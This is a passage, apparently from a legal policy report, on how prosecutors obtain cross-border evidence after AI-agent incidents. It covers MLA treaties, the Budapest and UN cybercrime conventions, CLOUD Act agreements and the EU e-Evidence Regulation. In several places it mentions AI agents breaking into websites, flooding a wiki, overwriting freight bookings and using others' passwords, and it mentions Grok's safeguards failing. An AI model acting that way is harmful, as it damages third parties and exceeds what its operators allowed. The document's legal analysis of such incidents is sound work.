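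The department gave two main reasons. It objected that France was using criminal law to regulate a "public square" for free expression, contrary to the First Amendment. In a passage quoted by WDEZ, it also accused France of trying to draw the United States into a "politically charged criminal proceeding" aimed at a social media platform's business. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk welcomed the news and posted "This needs to stop".

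The Paris prosecutors replied that they knew nothing of the letter. In a statement quoted in CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026), they stressed the independence of the French judiciary. The letter was addressed to the ministry, so they may well not have seen it.

The American objection is stronger for some allegations than for others. A US court could hardly help prosecute a company over Holocaust denial or the way it ranks political posts. But the US Department of Justice's budget request describes prosecutions of people who used AI to make sexual images of children. It is harder to say whether a company is complicit when its users ask for such images, and American and French law may differ on this. That would have been a reason to consider this part of the case separately, but the reported passages of the letter treat the investigation as a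 single attempt to regulate speech.

The French prosecutors had made this response easier by combining so much in one case. They also suspected that someone had stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of Musk's companies before a stock market listing, and they alerted the US authorities. A request limited to the images of children would have been harder to dismiss as political. It might still have failed, because the administration was also defending X in other disputes. In September the US Department of Justice applied to support X and Musk in their court challenge to an EU decision against them, according to its *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026).

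Musk did not appear on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explained that in May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. The prosecutors' nine accusations include complicity in possessing sexual images of minors, distributing sexual deepfakes, denying crimes against humanity and fraudulently extracting data. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which in French procedure comes before any decision on a trial. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

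The judges had apparently not taken that step by late August. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported that Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section at the Paris prosecutor's office, was calling for it in a book due out on 2 September.

France can therefore continue without American help, but it has to rely on what it found in the Paris office, what witnesses are willing to say and what X and Grok published. It cannot make an engineer in California explain why Grok's safeguards failed. It could question Musk if he came to France, as it questioned Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, after police arrested him near Paris in 2024. Lawfare saw no real chance of the same happening to Musk, since Durov is a French citizen and Musk has the US government's support.

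The second reason for the refusal is the main worry for victims of AI agents. An agent's break-in has little to do with free speech, but any prosecution of an American developer could be described as an attempt to regulate its business.

### When no answer comes

In September 2026 the Washington Post reported that several European countries had asked the Justice Department for help investigating associates of the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and had received no reply. The New Republic's *Trump's DOJ Ghosts European Officials Investigating Epstein* names Poland, Norway and Latvia, and notes that Britain, which wanted unredacted copies of some files, did not comment publicly. Raw Story's *Trump's DOJ ghosts five European nations hunting Jeffrey Epstein's global network* (2026) also includes Britain and Germany. Norway's police seem to have been more careful in their wording, saying that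 the department "has not at this time approved" the request (quoted in Shalev, *French Prosecutor Counts 26 Epstein Victims, DOJ Ignores Europe*, 2026).

The lack of a reply is hard to interpret. The Epstein files are politically sensitive in Washington, but the office that handles the requests was overloaded anyway, and several months without a reply would be normal for MLA. For a prosecutor, silence can be worse than a refusal, because a refusal at least shows which part of the request to change.

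The same office can help a great deal when it is willing. After gunmen killed two French prison officers while freeing the drug trafficker Mohamed Amra in 2024, it carried out dozens of French requests covering more than 175 electronic accounts. French and Romanian police later arrested Amra and ten alleged accomplices. The same treaty between France and the United States applied in X's case, so it does not explain why the two cases went differently. Amra was wanted over two killings, which are crimes everywhere, and no one in the US government had a reason to protect him.

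### Joint teams and coordinated operations

States can avoid some of the delay by investigating together from the start. In a joint investigation team, two or more countries sign an agreement to work on a particular case for a fixed period. Each member gathers evidence at home under its own law and can share it with the others without a new MLA request. Eurojust helps set up and fund these teams, and countries outside the EU can join them.

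France and the Netherlands formed a joint investigation team in April 2020 to investigate EncroChat, a company selling encrypted phones that were popular with criminals. Its servers were in France, where police got into the network and read messages as users sent them. By June 2023, police around the world had arrested more than 6,500 people and seized or frozen almost €900 million. The team gathered evidence quickly, but defendants in several countries disputed the use of the messages in court.

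Police have also worked together against ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's files and demand money. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and forces from several other countries took down 34 servers belonging to LockBit, a gang that had attacked more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries. Israel later extradited one of LockBit's alleged developers to the United States.

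These operations had several advantages that an agent case may lack. Everyone involved agreed the conduct was criminal. The important servers were in countries that wanted to help, and police could seize them instead of asking a company for records. The investigators had months to prepare in secret, whereas an agent incident may be over in four days and in the news within a week. Above all, no participating government had an interest in protecting the target.

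A joint team could still help the countries where OpenAI's agents misused websites. Austria, Poland, Canada and Australia each have a fairly small case, and without a team each would have to send the United States its own request for much the same logs. Together they could show a larger total harm and send one well-drafted request. They could also compare evidence from sites that no single country would have connected.

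But the team would need the United States as a member to get the logs without an MLA request. An agreement between the EU and the United States allows joint teams, so the obstacle is American willingness more than the law. American authorities might be willing to join if they were already investigating the same developer and wanted evidence from the foreign victims. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that officials sometimes oppose a developer from their own country, although a state attorney general cannot answer an MLA request on behalf of the federal government.

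### Requests to a state that may be behind the attack

In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, cyberattacks overwhelmed the websites of its government, banks and newspapers. Estonian prosecutors traced some of the activity to Russia and asked for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty between the two countries. Russia refused, saying the treaty did not cover what Estonia wanted. The only person convicted was a student living in Estonia, who paid a fine.

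China has an MLA agreement with the United States, but a 2018 law bars people and organisations in China from giving evidence to foreign authorities for a criminal case without government approval. A Chinese AI company that wanted to help a foreign victim could therefore break the law by sending its logs, even after an accident with no connection to the state.

A request for legal assistance can harm an investigation when the government receiving it is itself a suspect. The request has to set out the facts, so it shows the suspected attacker how much the investigators know and which accounts to wipe. Prosecutors may prefer to look for evidence elsewhere, as the Netherlands and its partners did after a Russian-made missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Their joint team used intercepted calls, photographs and witnesses, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three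 men in their absence. None of them has gone to prison, because Russia does not extradite its citizens and the Dutch authorities have not been able to take the one Ukrainian among them into custody.

The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 was probably Chinese, but it used an American company's model, so the best record of what its agents did was in the United States. The victims' governments could request that record from the US government and would need China's help only to identify and arrest the people responsible. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, it would have controlled any such record, and investigators would have had to rely on the victims' logs and any servers the group had rented abroad.

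## What the cybercrime treaties have delivered

If a company deletes a log after one month, a mutual legal assistance (MLA) request that takes ten months cannot recover it. The Budapest Convention, formally the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, partly solves this problem by letting police in one member country ask another to preserve data immediately, then apply for the data itself later. The UN Convention against Cybercrime copies much of this system for a wider group of countries, but it is not yet in force.

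### Freezing data under the Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention requires its parties to criminalise certain acts, give their police suitable powers and help one another. These acts include breaking into computers, intercepting private data, damaging data or systems, and computer fraud. Because every party must treat them as crimes, a request for help investigating one should rarely fail for lack of dual criminality.

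The powers and the duty to help cover electronic evidence of any crime. If an AI agent running hospital equipment killed a patient, prosecutors investigating a negligent death could use the treaty to seek the agent's logs, even though negligent death is not one of the treaty's offences.

The most useful power in an agent case is expedited preservation. Under Article 16, each party's authorities must be able to make a company keep specified data it already holds. The order can last up to 90 days, and a party may allow renewals. Article 29 lets one party ask another to use this power, so police in Lisbon can ask the American authorities to preserve a log before anyone has drafted the MLA request. They have to name the offence, summarise the facts, describe the data and state that a formal request will follow. They don't need to show probable cause, because nobody hands over the data at this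 stage.

For the Convention's own offences, the requested state cannot insist on dual criminality before preserving data. This helps when it is unclear whether anyone intended a break-in, because police can have the log preserved before that question is settled. The requested state can still refuse on political grounds or to protect its essential interests.

Article 35 of the Budapest Convention requires each party to run a contact point 24 hours a day, seven days a week, with staff who can arrange the preservation of data, give technical and legal advice and help find suspects. An officer who discovers an intrusion on a Friday evening should be able to contact another country's staff without waiting until Monday.

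A preservation request also has to reach the right company. If a state preserving connection records finds that a provider in another country carried part of the communication, Article 30 says it must give the requesting state enough traffic data to identify that provider. Traffic data shows where a communication came from, where it went and when, but not its content. In the Kenyan example, the rented server in Singapore connected both to the freight company and to the American model. Investigators could therefore use the host's records to identify the American company within days, without waiting for the Brazilian firm to name the model it used. A lawyer might object that these were two separate communications. The drafters were thinking of hackers who move from one computer to the next, which is not quite the same as a program that queries a model between steps.

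Article 32 lets police obtain data from another party's territory without that state's permission in two situations. They may read anything public, such as DseWiki's server logs, and they may receive other data with the voluntary consent of someone who has lawful authority to disclose it. In a guidance note on this article, listed in Eurojust's *The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and cross border access to electronic evidence* (2024), the Convention's committee advises that service providers can rarely give valid consent, because they hold their users' data without controlling it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a developer's records of its own tests, because no customer is involved. OpenAI would therefore probably not have needed an American court order to voluntarily give Austrian police the logs of the agents that flooded DseWiki.

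### Who has joined

The Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties to the convention as of July 2026, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria. Every EU country is a party except Ireland, which has signed but not ratified. The exception is awkward because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their main EU subsidiaries in Dublin.

China, India and Russia are the most important absentees. Russia helped prepare the treaty but was the only Council of Europe member that never signed it. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, Russian representatives concluded that one of the treaty's articles infringed their country's sovereignty. Alexander Seger, the former executive secretary of the Convention's committee, considers this a misreading. Russia's public complaints have mostly been about Article 32.

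Of the five countries in the freight case, Brazil, Portugal and the United States are parties. Kenya has been invited to join, and the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists the invitation as valid until October 2029. Until Kenya joins, its police cannot rely on Article 29. Singapore is neither a party nor on the list of invited states.

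Kenya could try Interpol or a separate 24/7 network run by the G7 countries. Ng writes in *Legal cooperation to overcome jurisdictional and territorial limits in cybercrime investigations* that the G7 network has more than 70 member countries and is meant to preserve digital evidence for later transfer through legal channels. But membership of a police network doesn't create a treaty duty to act, so Kenya would depend on the other country's goodwill and domestic law.

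### What a preservation request saves

Suppose the model's developer deletes each log after 30 days and MLA takes ten months (about 300 days). The agent overwrites the bookings on day 0. Police from a country in the Convention send a formal request on day 60, so the records should arrive around day 360. For simplicity, assume that the company freezes data on the day the police ask, for 90 days at a time.

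| | No preservation request | Request on day 5 | Request on day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the incident | Deleted on day 30 | Saved | Deleted ten days earlier |
| Other logs saved from the account | None | Day −25 to day 5 | Day 10 to day 40 |
| First freeze ends | No freeze | Day 95 | Day 130 |
| Renewals needed to reach day 360 | None | Days 95, 185 and 275 | Days 130, 220 and 310 |

The police who never asked for preservation would gain little by sending the formal request sooner. If they had sent it on day 1, the records would still have been due on day 301, which is 271 days after the company deleted the log.

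The request on day 5 saves the log and the previous 25 days of the account's activity, which may show whether the agent had used other people's passwords before. It covers only data the company already has, so if the agent is still working on day 6, the police need another request for the later records.

They then have to keep the freeze in place for almost a year. Three renewals would extend it to day 365, five days after the records are due, but the log could be lost if they miss one. Article 29 of the treaty gives some protection by requiring the data to be preserved for at least 60 days, in this case until day 65, so that the formal request can arrive. Once the request arrives, the requested state must keep the data preserved until it decides whether to grant it.

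That duty falls on the state, which needs a way to impose it on the company. The US preservation statute requires a company to keep records for 90 days after the authorities ask, and for another 90 if they renew the request, but it doesn't mention a second renewal. On a narrow reading, the company could delete the log on day 185. To prevent that, US prosecutors would have to persuade it to wait or go to court sooner. The statute is also part of the 1986 law on electronic communications, which may not cover an agent's exchanges with a model.

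The request on day 40 is too late for the log of the incident, but it could still obtain other evidence. If the agent went on collecting prices after day 10, later logs may show it treating other booking forms the same way, and may record the exact version of the model. Account and payment records will probably still exist, as will anything the company's safety systems flagged. The police would have to rely on the Brazilian firm's copy of the incident log, if it kept one.

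Day 5 is an ambitious target. In the earlier timeline for the freight case, the police did not learn the American company's name until day 35. If the customer had a zero-retention agreement, there might be no data to freeze even on day 5.

### How much police use these tools

The evidence on how much the treaties are used is old and fairly discouraging. In the UN's 2013 study of cybercrime, 24/7 networks handled only about 3 percent of the cybercrime cases police encountered in the countries that replied. Almost 60 percent of formal requests relied on bilateral treaties, and about 20 percent on multilateral ones such as the Budapest Convention. The Convention had about 40 parties then, half as many as now, so its share may well have grown.

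Some states also lacked the domestic powers to use it properly. In 2012, the Convention's committee assessed the preservation articles and found that many parties relied on searches, seizures or production orders instead of a dedicated preservation power. Those measures can preserve data, but they usually require more justification, which takes time. CADE Project's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that 54 percent of states worldwide had specific powers for electronic evidence broadly in place by the end of 2025, while many others still used general search rules. That figure counts laws and does not show how often police use them.

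Joining the Convention has not made mutual legal assistance (MLA) quick. In the committee's 2014 assessment, more than a decade after the treaty opened for signature, parties reported long delays. The Council of Europe acknowledges that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to court decisions, and attributes this partly to the difficulty of getting evidence from other countries.

The Convention's supporters also cite benefits that are harder to count. According to the Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols*, hundreds of practitioners share experience and form relationships that help in particular cases, including emergencies. This is plausible, since a prosecutor who knows a colleague in Washington can find out why a request has stalled, but it is the organisation's own account of its treaty. Regis credits the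 Convention with reducing legal uncertainty in some contexts and finds its implementation uneven. That paper compares laws and uses no data from casework.

Judging whether preservation works would require knowing how many requests each country received, how long companies took to freeze the data, and how often investigators later obtained it. The last number matters most, because a country could have every log frozen on the day of the request and still release none of them.

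### The Second Additional Protocol

States have also tried to shorten the next stage. The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in May 2022, would let an authority in one country order a company in another to disclose subscriber information, such as an account holder's name, address and payment details. If the company did not comply within 30 days, the authority could ask the government of the company's country to enforce the order.

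A government asked to enforce another's order would have 45 days to serve it on the company, which would then have 20 days to produce subscriber information or 45 days to produce traffic data. In an emergency, police could obtain stored content through the 24/7 contact points without first making an MLA request. The protocol also provides for joint investigation teams and for hearing witnesses by video.

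In the freight case, enforcement through the American government could produce the name on the model account after 65 days. The model's inputs and outputs would still require MLA, because they are content and overwriting freight bookings is not an emergency. The protocol defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, which an agent changing drug doses in a hospital would pose.

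None of this is available yet, because the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* is not in force. Of its 52 signatories, only Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica have ratified it, with Costa Rica the most recent in April 2026. The protocol can enter into force no sooner than three months after a fifth ratification. Even if a fifth state had ratified on 5 December 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 April 2027.

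A fifth ratification might not help victims of AI agents much, because the protocol binds only the states that ratify it. The United States signed it the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it.

### The UN convention

Russia responded to the Budapest Convention by promoting its own treaty. Meduza traces the project to a draft that Russia presented in July 2016 at a forum held under the auspices of the FSB, Russia's security service. The UN General Assembly adopted a much narrower text in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025.

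Many of its powers will look familiar to anyone who has used the Budapest Convention. Like that treaty, the text published by the Council of the European Union provides for preservation orders of up to 90 days, with renewals if national law allows them. Several other provisions would suit AI cases:

- Under Article 28, authorities must be able to order anyone who knows how a system works to provide the information needed for a search. An engineer might have to explain how a developer stores and labels its logs.
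- Article 40 lets witnesses in one country testify by video to a court in another, where national law permits.
- The same article lets authorities send information abroad without waiting for a request. A government that found a local developer's agents had damaged a foreign company could tell that country's police, who might otherwise never find out.

The two treaties differ mainly in the crimes for which states must share evidence. The Budapest Convention covers electronic evidence of any crime. The UN convention covers only its own offences and any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum penalty of at least four years in prison. In Germany, negligently causing a death carries up to five years and negligently injuring someone up to three. If a hospital's agent killed one patient and injured another, the UN convention would cover evidence about the death but not the injury. It would cover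 a new offence of running a dangerous agent without reasonable containment only if the maximum sentence were at least four years.

*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported on 4 December that 96 countries had signed the convention and three had ratified it. The treaty needs 40 ratifications and, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*, will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth.

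| | Budapest Convention | Second Additional Protocol | UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 2001 | 2022 | 2025 |
| States bound or ready to be | 82 | 4 | 3 |
| In force | Since 2004 | No, needs 5 | No, needs 40 |
| United States | Party | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| China | Outside | Outside | Signed, not ratified |

Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam all attached conditions when they ratified the treaty. All three rejected the clause that would let another state take a dispute about the treaty to the International Court of Justice, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. If one of them refused to preserve a log, the requesting state could complain but not sue there. Azerbaijan will also treat unauthorised access as a crime only if the intruder got past security measures and intended to obtain data or had another dishonest or criminal intent. Russia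 plans to attach its own reservations, according to Meduza, which expected the treaty to reach the Russian parliament by the end of 2026.

Even after it takes effect, the UN convention would not help investigators get records in the United States unless the US government changed its mind and joined. It could help more with Chinese developers. If China ratified it, a victim state without an MLA treaty with China would have a legal basis for a request, though China could still refuse by citing its essential interests.

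### Objections to the UN convention

Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, were among the organisations that opposed the treaty. They object mainly that each state decides what counts as a serious crime by setting its own penalties. A government that punishes criticism of its leader with five years in prison could use the treaty to ask for a critic's messages. Article 24 requires safeguards such as proportionality and, "as appropriate", review by a judge, but each state applies them through its own laws.

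In a statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, Microsoft argued that the treaty's offence of unauthorised access risked "criminalizing practices that secure the digital ecosystem", since security researchers often look for weaknesses without the owner's permission. Article 7 allows states to require dishonest intent, as Azerbaijan has done, but doesn't oblige them to. The treaty's explicit protection for authorised testing is in a separate article about hacking tools.

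Supporters reply that much of the world has no workable arrangement for sharing electronic evidence. At the signing, UN secretary-general António Guterres called the treaty a historic step towards a safer digital world, according to Global Issues' *Sixty-five nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025). Supporters can also cite Article 6, which bars interpreting the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights, and states' right to refuse requests that amount to political persecution. The Biden administration took a middle position in late 2024, when one of its officials told a UN committee that states must combine the new powers with strong domestic safeguards and oversight.

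The right to refuse a request for data protects people when the country holding their data is willing to refuse. It does nothing for a dissident whose data is in an autocracy friendly to the requesting government, because neither government has a reason to object. Agent logs make this more worrying, since an agent that manages somebody's email and calendar may record far more about its user than a few messages would reveal.

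### Would it cover AI incidents?

In *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, Marotta and Madnick (2025) tried to measure how well the UN convention would deal with AI-related cybercrime. They selected more than 70 incidents from 2023 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and sorted them by type. Scams using deepfakes and other synthetic media made up 33 percent. Malicious uses of AI tools, a category that includes autonomous attacks, made up 11 percent, or about eight incidents.

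Each type of harm was scored from one to three on how common it was, how well the treaty covered it, how many countries it affected and how complex it was, for a maximum of 12 points. Deepfake scams and child sexual abuse material each scored ten, which was rated "highly effective". Harmful outputs, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, scored lowest, with five.

These totals do not measure effectiveness. Common and complicated crimes earn more points, so the treaty would score higher if deepfake scams became more frequent. Six of the ten points for these scams come from their frequency and complexity, and only two from what the treaty contains. Harmful outputs received two points for frequency, although the paper's scale allows them only one. Some of the incidents, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, are not really cybercrimes. The treaty was also not in force, so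 the paper could assess only its text.

More usefully, they separately rate the treaty's coverage as strong on child abuse material, moderate on malicious AI tools and limited on harmful outputs. They also find that the articles on MLA and 24/7 contacts give no detail on how to share, interpret or check evidence specific to AI, a practical gap that matters more for investigators. For example, a contact point could receive an agent's log within hours but not know whether it was complete.

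Marotta and Madnick recommend interpretive guidance or annexes on AI, along with shared forensic standards. The Budapest committee could start sooner, because its treaty is in force and it already issues guidance notes on subjects such as botnets and ransomware. A note on AI agents could list the records that contact points should preserve, including tool calls, the exact model version and messages between agents.

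Some governments would rather add new crimes to the UN convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals for an additional protocol. China wants to criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI, and possibly hold companies liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's much longer list includes extremism, offences involving historical content, the criminal use of AI, and a catch-all clause for other intentional acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems.

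The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain wants states to ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements leave a gap. Anjum and Abdalla say the convention's technology-neutral wording already covers many crimes committed with AI. Propp expects a UN meeting in January to consider whether to negotiate a protocol, and sees it as another chance for Russia to pursue its efforts to control information.

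An unintended break-in by an AI agent might pass the British test, since neither cybercrime treaty requires states to make it a crime. But neither the Chinese offence nor the Russian catch-all would cover it, because both are limited to intentional acts.

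## Orders sent directly to companies abroad

Some states now let their authorities skip mutual legal assistance (MLA) and send an order directly to the foreign company that holds the evidence. The Second Additional Protocol would allow this for subscriber information, but it is not in force. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation and the agreements the United States makes under its CLOUD Act are in force, and both can produce some of a customer's records within days. Neither seems to cover the logs of a developer's own tests, which held the decisive evidence in the Hugging Face case.

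### Yahoo in Belgium, Microsoft in Ireland

More than half of criminal investigations now include a request for electronic evidence from another country, according to Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges*. Often the only foreign element is the email provider. In Shurson's example, police investigating a murder in Paris with a French victim and suspect need an American court order because the suspect used an American email service.

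American law bans providers from giving foreign governments the content of messages, but does not stop them from volunteering account details and connection records. Companies could always refuse, but Sachoulidou (2024), in *Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters*, notes that European investigators often ended up relying on this voluntary cooperation.

Belgian courts instead tried to compel companies abroad to hand over data. When a prosecutor demanded user data from Yahoo, the company replied that a Belgian order could not bind a business in the United States. Belgium's Court of Cassation disagreed because no Belgian official had gone abroad, Yahoo had to deliver the data in Belgium, and it offered its services to people there. An appeals court later reached a similar conclusion about Skype, a Luxembourg company, even though Luxembourg law prohibited the disclosure.

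American prosecutors had a different problem, because the company was in the United States but the data was abroad. In December 2013, a judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft refused to hand over the emails, which it stored in Dublin, and in 2016 an appeals court held that the warrant could not compel it to do so. The Supreme Court had already heard the government's appeal when Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act in March 2018. The Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they possess or control, wherever they store it, so the Court dismissed the case as moot. An American AI company is therefore unlikely to avoid a US warrant by storing its logs abroad.

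### CLOUD Act agreements

The Act also lets the US government sign agreements that lift the ban on giving content to foreign authorities. The attorney general, with the secretary of state's consent, must first certify that the other country's law adequately protects privacy and civil liberties. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement.

Under the agreement with Britain, a British judge can approve an order under British law. A designated British office then checks it and sends it to the American company, which replies directly. No American judge sees the order, and the police do not have to show probable cause. A company that thinks the order breaches the agreement can object to the British office and then to the US Justice Department, which can block the order.

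The orders must concern serious crime, which the British agreement defines as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. They must identify a particular person, account or device. They may not target Americans, anyone located in the United States or a company incorporated there, and a government may not use them to collect evidence for a third country.

Britain's agreement has been in force since October 2022 and Australia's since January 2024. Shurson described talks with Canada and the EU as continuing in September 2025. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) still listed the EU agreement as under negotiation in June 2026.

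In November 2024 the US Justice Department told Congress that Britain had issued 20,142 orders to American companies in about two years. More than 99 percent were for interception, meaning the live collection of communications, and only a few dozen were for stored data. American authorities sent 63 orders to British companies over the same period. The agreement has clearly been useful to British police, but mostly for interception. It has hardly been tried on stored logs of past events, which are the kind of evidence an agent leaves behind.

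### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023) has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. It creates two orders that an authority in one member state can send to a company's office or representative in another.

| | Production order | Preservation order |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Hand over data it has already stored | Keep data it has already stored |
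| Deadline | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Without undue delay |
| How long it lasts | Until the company produces the data | 60 days, plus 30 if needed, and longer once a request for the data follows |
| Offences covered | Any, for account details; more serious or listed offences for traffic and content | Any |
| Who must approve it | A prosecutor or judge for account details; a judge for traffic and content | A prosecutor or judge |

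For traffic and content data, the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, a year less than the UN convention's threshold for serious crime. The EU threshold does not apply to computer intrusion and certain other offences, which often leave only electronic evidence. An emergency requires an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, including through damage to critical infrastructure.

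The rules apply to companies outside the EU if they offer services there and have a substantial connection to it, such as an office, a significant number of users or marketing aimed at a member state. A company designates an EU establishment to receive orders or, if it has none, appoints a legal representative. Ireland is at the centre of the system because so many technology companies have their European offices there (The Irish Times, *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre*, 2026). Member states must be able to fine a company up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for ignoring an order, and the company and its representative are both liable.

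When an order seeks traffic or content data, the issuing authority usually has to send a copy to the authorities in the state where the company receives its orders. Those authorities have ten days to refuse the order if it would violate legal privilege or press freedom, manifestly breach a fundamental right, or lead to a second prosecution for the same acts. They can also refuse if the conduct is not a crime in their own country, unless the issuing authority classifies it as one of the listed types of offence, which include computer-related crime, and it is punishable by at least three years in prison. An Austrian court investigating a serious computer offence could therefore overcome an Irish objection that the conduct is not a crime in Ireland. The court would still need an offence under Austrian law, which is difficult to establish when nobody intended the break-in.

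This second check was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to *The use of electronic evidence in the European area of freedom, security*, which counts 841 amendments from the European Parliament. The final text makes a large exception: the issuing authority does not have to notify anyone if it reasonably believes that the offence took place in its own state and that the person whose data it wants lives there.

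### The first months

Authorities had begun sending orders by late September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), although some member states, including France, were still adopting the laws they needed. *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques* (Loupia, 2026) reported that German and Italian judges could already use the system but French magistrates could not, and that several of the French magistrates had appealed to the government.

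Even where judges could issue orders, the delay meant that an authority might not know where to send them. A separate directive required companies to name their EU contact under national laws due in February 2026, but Salgado and colleagues found that many states had missed the deadline. Judge-Raza (2026), in *EU e-Evidence*, expected temporary channels and delays in connecting companies to the new system, and warned companies that these would not suspend their duty to respond.

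No figures exist yet on how many orders companies have received or answered on time. The Commission has to publish annual statistics, so the first should appear in 2027.

### Is an AI company a service provider?

The e-Evidence Regulation covers telephone, email and messaging companies and businesses that manage internet addresses. It also covers other online services if they let users communicate with each other, or if they store or process data for users and storage is "a defining component" of the service. The recitals, which explain how to read the articles, exclude services whose users can communicate only with the provider, unless they meet the storage condition. A simple chatbot could therefore fall outside the Regulation, since its users communicate only with the company's model.

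A hosted agent is easier to include if it keeps a customer's files, remembers earlier jobs and lets the customer return to them, because storage is then a large part of what the customer is paying for. The case for including an API is weaker if it receives text, returns text and keeps a copy for 30 days to detect abuse, because that storage serves the company more than the customer. Under a zero-retention agreement, the company may store nothing.

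The Regulation probably covers hosted agents with files and memory, but it is doubtful that it covers a bare API, because the article requires storage to be a defining component of the service. A prosecutor could argue that a bare API qualifies because the recitals define processing as creating or manipulating data with computer power, which a language model does. But a recital cannot remove a condition that the article imposes. The result is strange for an investigator, who needs the model's inputs and outputs in both cases.

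gov.ie's *Definitions*, the Irish government's guidance, leaves each company to assess its own services. Its examples include marketplaces, cloud hosts and gaming platforms, but no AI products. If a company refused an order on this ground, the authorities in the state where it receives its orders would decide whether to enforce it, and the question could eventually reach the EU's Court of Justice.

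The British agreement with the United States is a better fit, because it covers companies that let the public process or store computer data, as AI companies do through their APIs. It is less clear whether the American ban on disclosure applies to these companies. For computer processing services, the US statute protects content only if the provider may not access it for other purposes. Terms that let the company train its models on a customer's conversations could therefore take those conversations outside the ban. Foreign police would then have less need of an agreement, because American law would not forbid the company to help them, though the company could still decline.

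### A customer's agent

Suppose the Portuguese importer had bought its shipping agent directly from the American company, as a hosted product with files and memory. On day 5, prosecutors in Lisbon send the company's EU office a preservation order, followed by a production order that a judge has approved. If Portuguese law treats the offence as committed in Portugal, the prosecutors do not have to notify the country where that office is.

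The company should produce the account holder's name, payment details and connection records within ten days. It will probably object that US law forbids it from producing the prompts and outputs, and it has ten days to explain the conflict. If the Portuguese authority still wants to uphold the order, it must ask a Portuguese court to review the order, and the company can wait for the ruling.

The court first decides whether American law applies and prohibits the disclosure. If it does, the court weighs the interests that law protects against the case's connection to each country, the seriousness of the offence and the consequences for the company. In this example the user is Portuguese, the victim is Kenyan and only the company is American, so the court might well uphold the order. The company would then have to choose between paying a European fine and breaking US law. Shurson expects such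 conflicts to be intractable unless companies keep European data in Europe or the EU and the United States reach an agreement.

Prosecutors can avoid the conflict by using only the preservation order and asking the US government for the content. As Judge-Raza points out, preserving data does not disclose it. The Regulation expressly allows prosecutors to follow a preservation order with an MLA request. MLA would still be slow, but once the prosecutors confirm that they have made the request, the company must keep the log for as long as the process takes. Under the American preservation statute, they would have needed repeated renewals of uncertain legal force.

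British police could get the content without MLA if the freight company were in Leeds and the agreement's other conditions were met. They would have to base the order on the overwritten bookings, because impairing a computer under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act carries up to ten years in prison. The login alone would not qualify, because unauthorised access under section 1 carries at most two years, which is below the agreement's threshold. If the importer were in Chicago, the police could not use the agreement, because they would be targeting someone in the United States.

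The original freight case is harder, because the American company's customer was the software firm in Brazil. The Regulation covers only data about services offered in the EU, and its recitals limit this to services offered "to the user in the Union". The American company could argue that it was serving a Brazilian user. Prosecutors could instead send an order to the Brazilian firm, if it had enough European customers or marketed to them. A website in Portuguese would be weak evidence of such marketing, since Brazilians also speak Portuguese, but prices in euros would help.

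Kenya could not use either system. An EU authority may not issue these orders to provide MLA to another country, and the CLOUD Act has a similar restriction. Kenyan police would have to hope Portugal opened its own investigation, then ask Portugal to share its findings.

An EU agreement with the United States would remove the conflict over content in many cases. Talks began in 2019, stalled while the EU negotiated its own rules, and resumed in 2023. But an agreement would probably not have helped French prosecutors investigate Grok's posts about Auschwitz, because the CLOUD Act forbids using orders under these agreements to infringe freedom of speech.

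### An agent under test

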